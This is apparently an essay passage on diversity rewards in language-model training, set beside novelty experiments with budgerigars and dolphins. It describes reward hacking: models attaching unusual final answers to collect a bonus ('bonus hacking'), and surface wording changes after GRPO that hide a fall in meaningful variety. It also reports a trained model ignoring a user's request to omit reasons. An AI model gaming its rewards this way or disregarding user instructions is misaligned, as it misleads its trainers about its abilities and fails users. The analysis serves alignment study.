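Both rewards depend only on final answers, so neither distinguishes between methods. If a problem has one correct answer, ten sound ways of reaching it count only once, even though ten different wrong answers count as ten. These rewards may help a model find a correct answer it would otherwise miss, but they don't directly encourage it to keep several ways of reaching that answer.

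### Novelty on the surface

A learner that earns rewards for being different may change whatever is easiest to change. Pryor and Chase describe an experiment by Manabe, Staddon and Cleaveland (1997) in which budgerigars earned food for calls that differed enough from their most recent ones, up to the last three. Most of the birds altered or recombined their calls, but one met the requirement by pecking the wall of its chamber. Pryor and Chase rightly count the pecking as novel behavior, but the experimenters presumably wanted a new call.

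Song and colleagues anticipated a similar trick, which they call bonus hacking. A model could keep its usual reasoning and attach an unusual final answer to collect the bonus. They left the final answer out of the update, so training changed only the reasoning before it.

Rewards based on wording would be especially easy to exploit. After GRPO, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model used more distinct four-word sequences, but the number of answers with different meanings fell from 2.95 to 2.31. A trainer who measured only wording would have thought the model had become more varied.

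Judging answers by meaning makes this harder, but people can still disagree about which differences matter. In one test, a user asked for a single suggestion of where to shop for a leather wallet, without the reasoning. Before training, the larger model answered "Amazon" all four times. After training with DARLING, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, with several reasons each time. Li and colleagues regard the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ, but a shopper would end up at the same store. The user had also asked not to hear the reasons. One example can't show how often this happens, but a higher average win rate could hide the problem.

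Trainers can reduce the incentive for trivial changes by rewarding larger changes more. *Training the Concept of Innovate in Dolphins* (2024) describes 12 bottlenose dolphins that learned to do something different on cue. A dolphin that switched to a very different type of behavior, such as from a jump to a vocal sound, got more fish and livelier cheering. A new variation on the same type earned a single small fish or a milder signal, such as a whistle or clap. By contrast, DARLING's classifier labels each pair of answers only as the same or different, so a small change that crosses its threshold earns as much as an entirely new idea.
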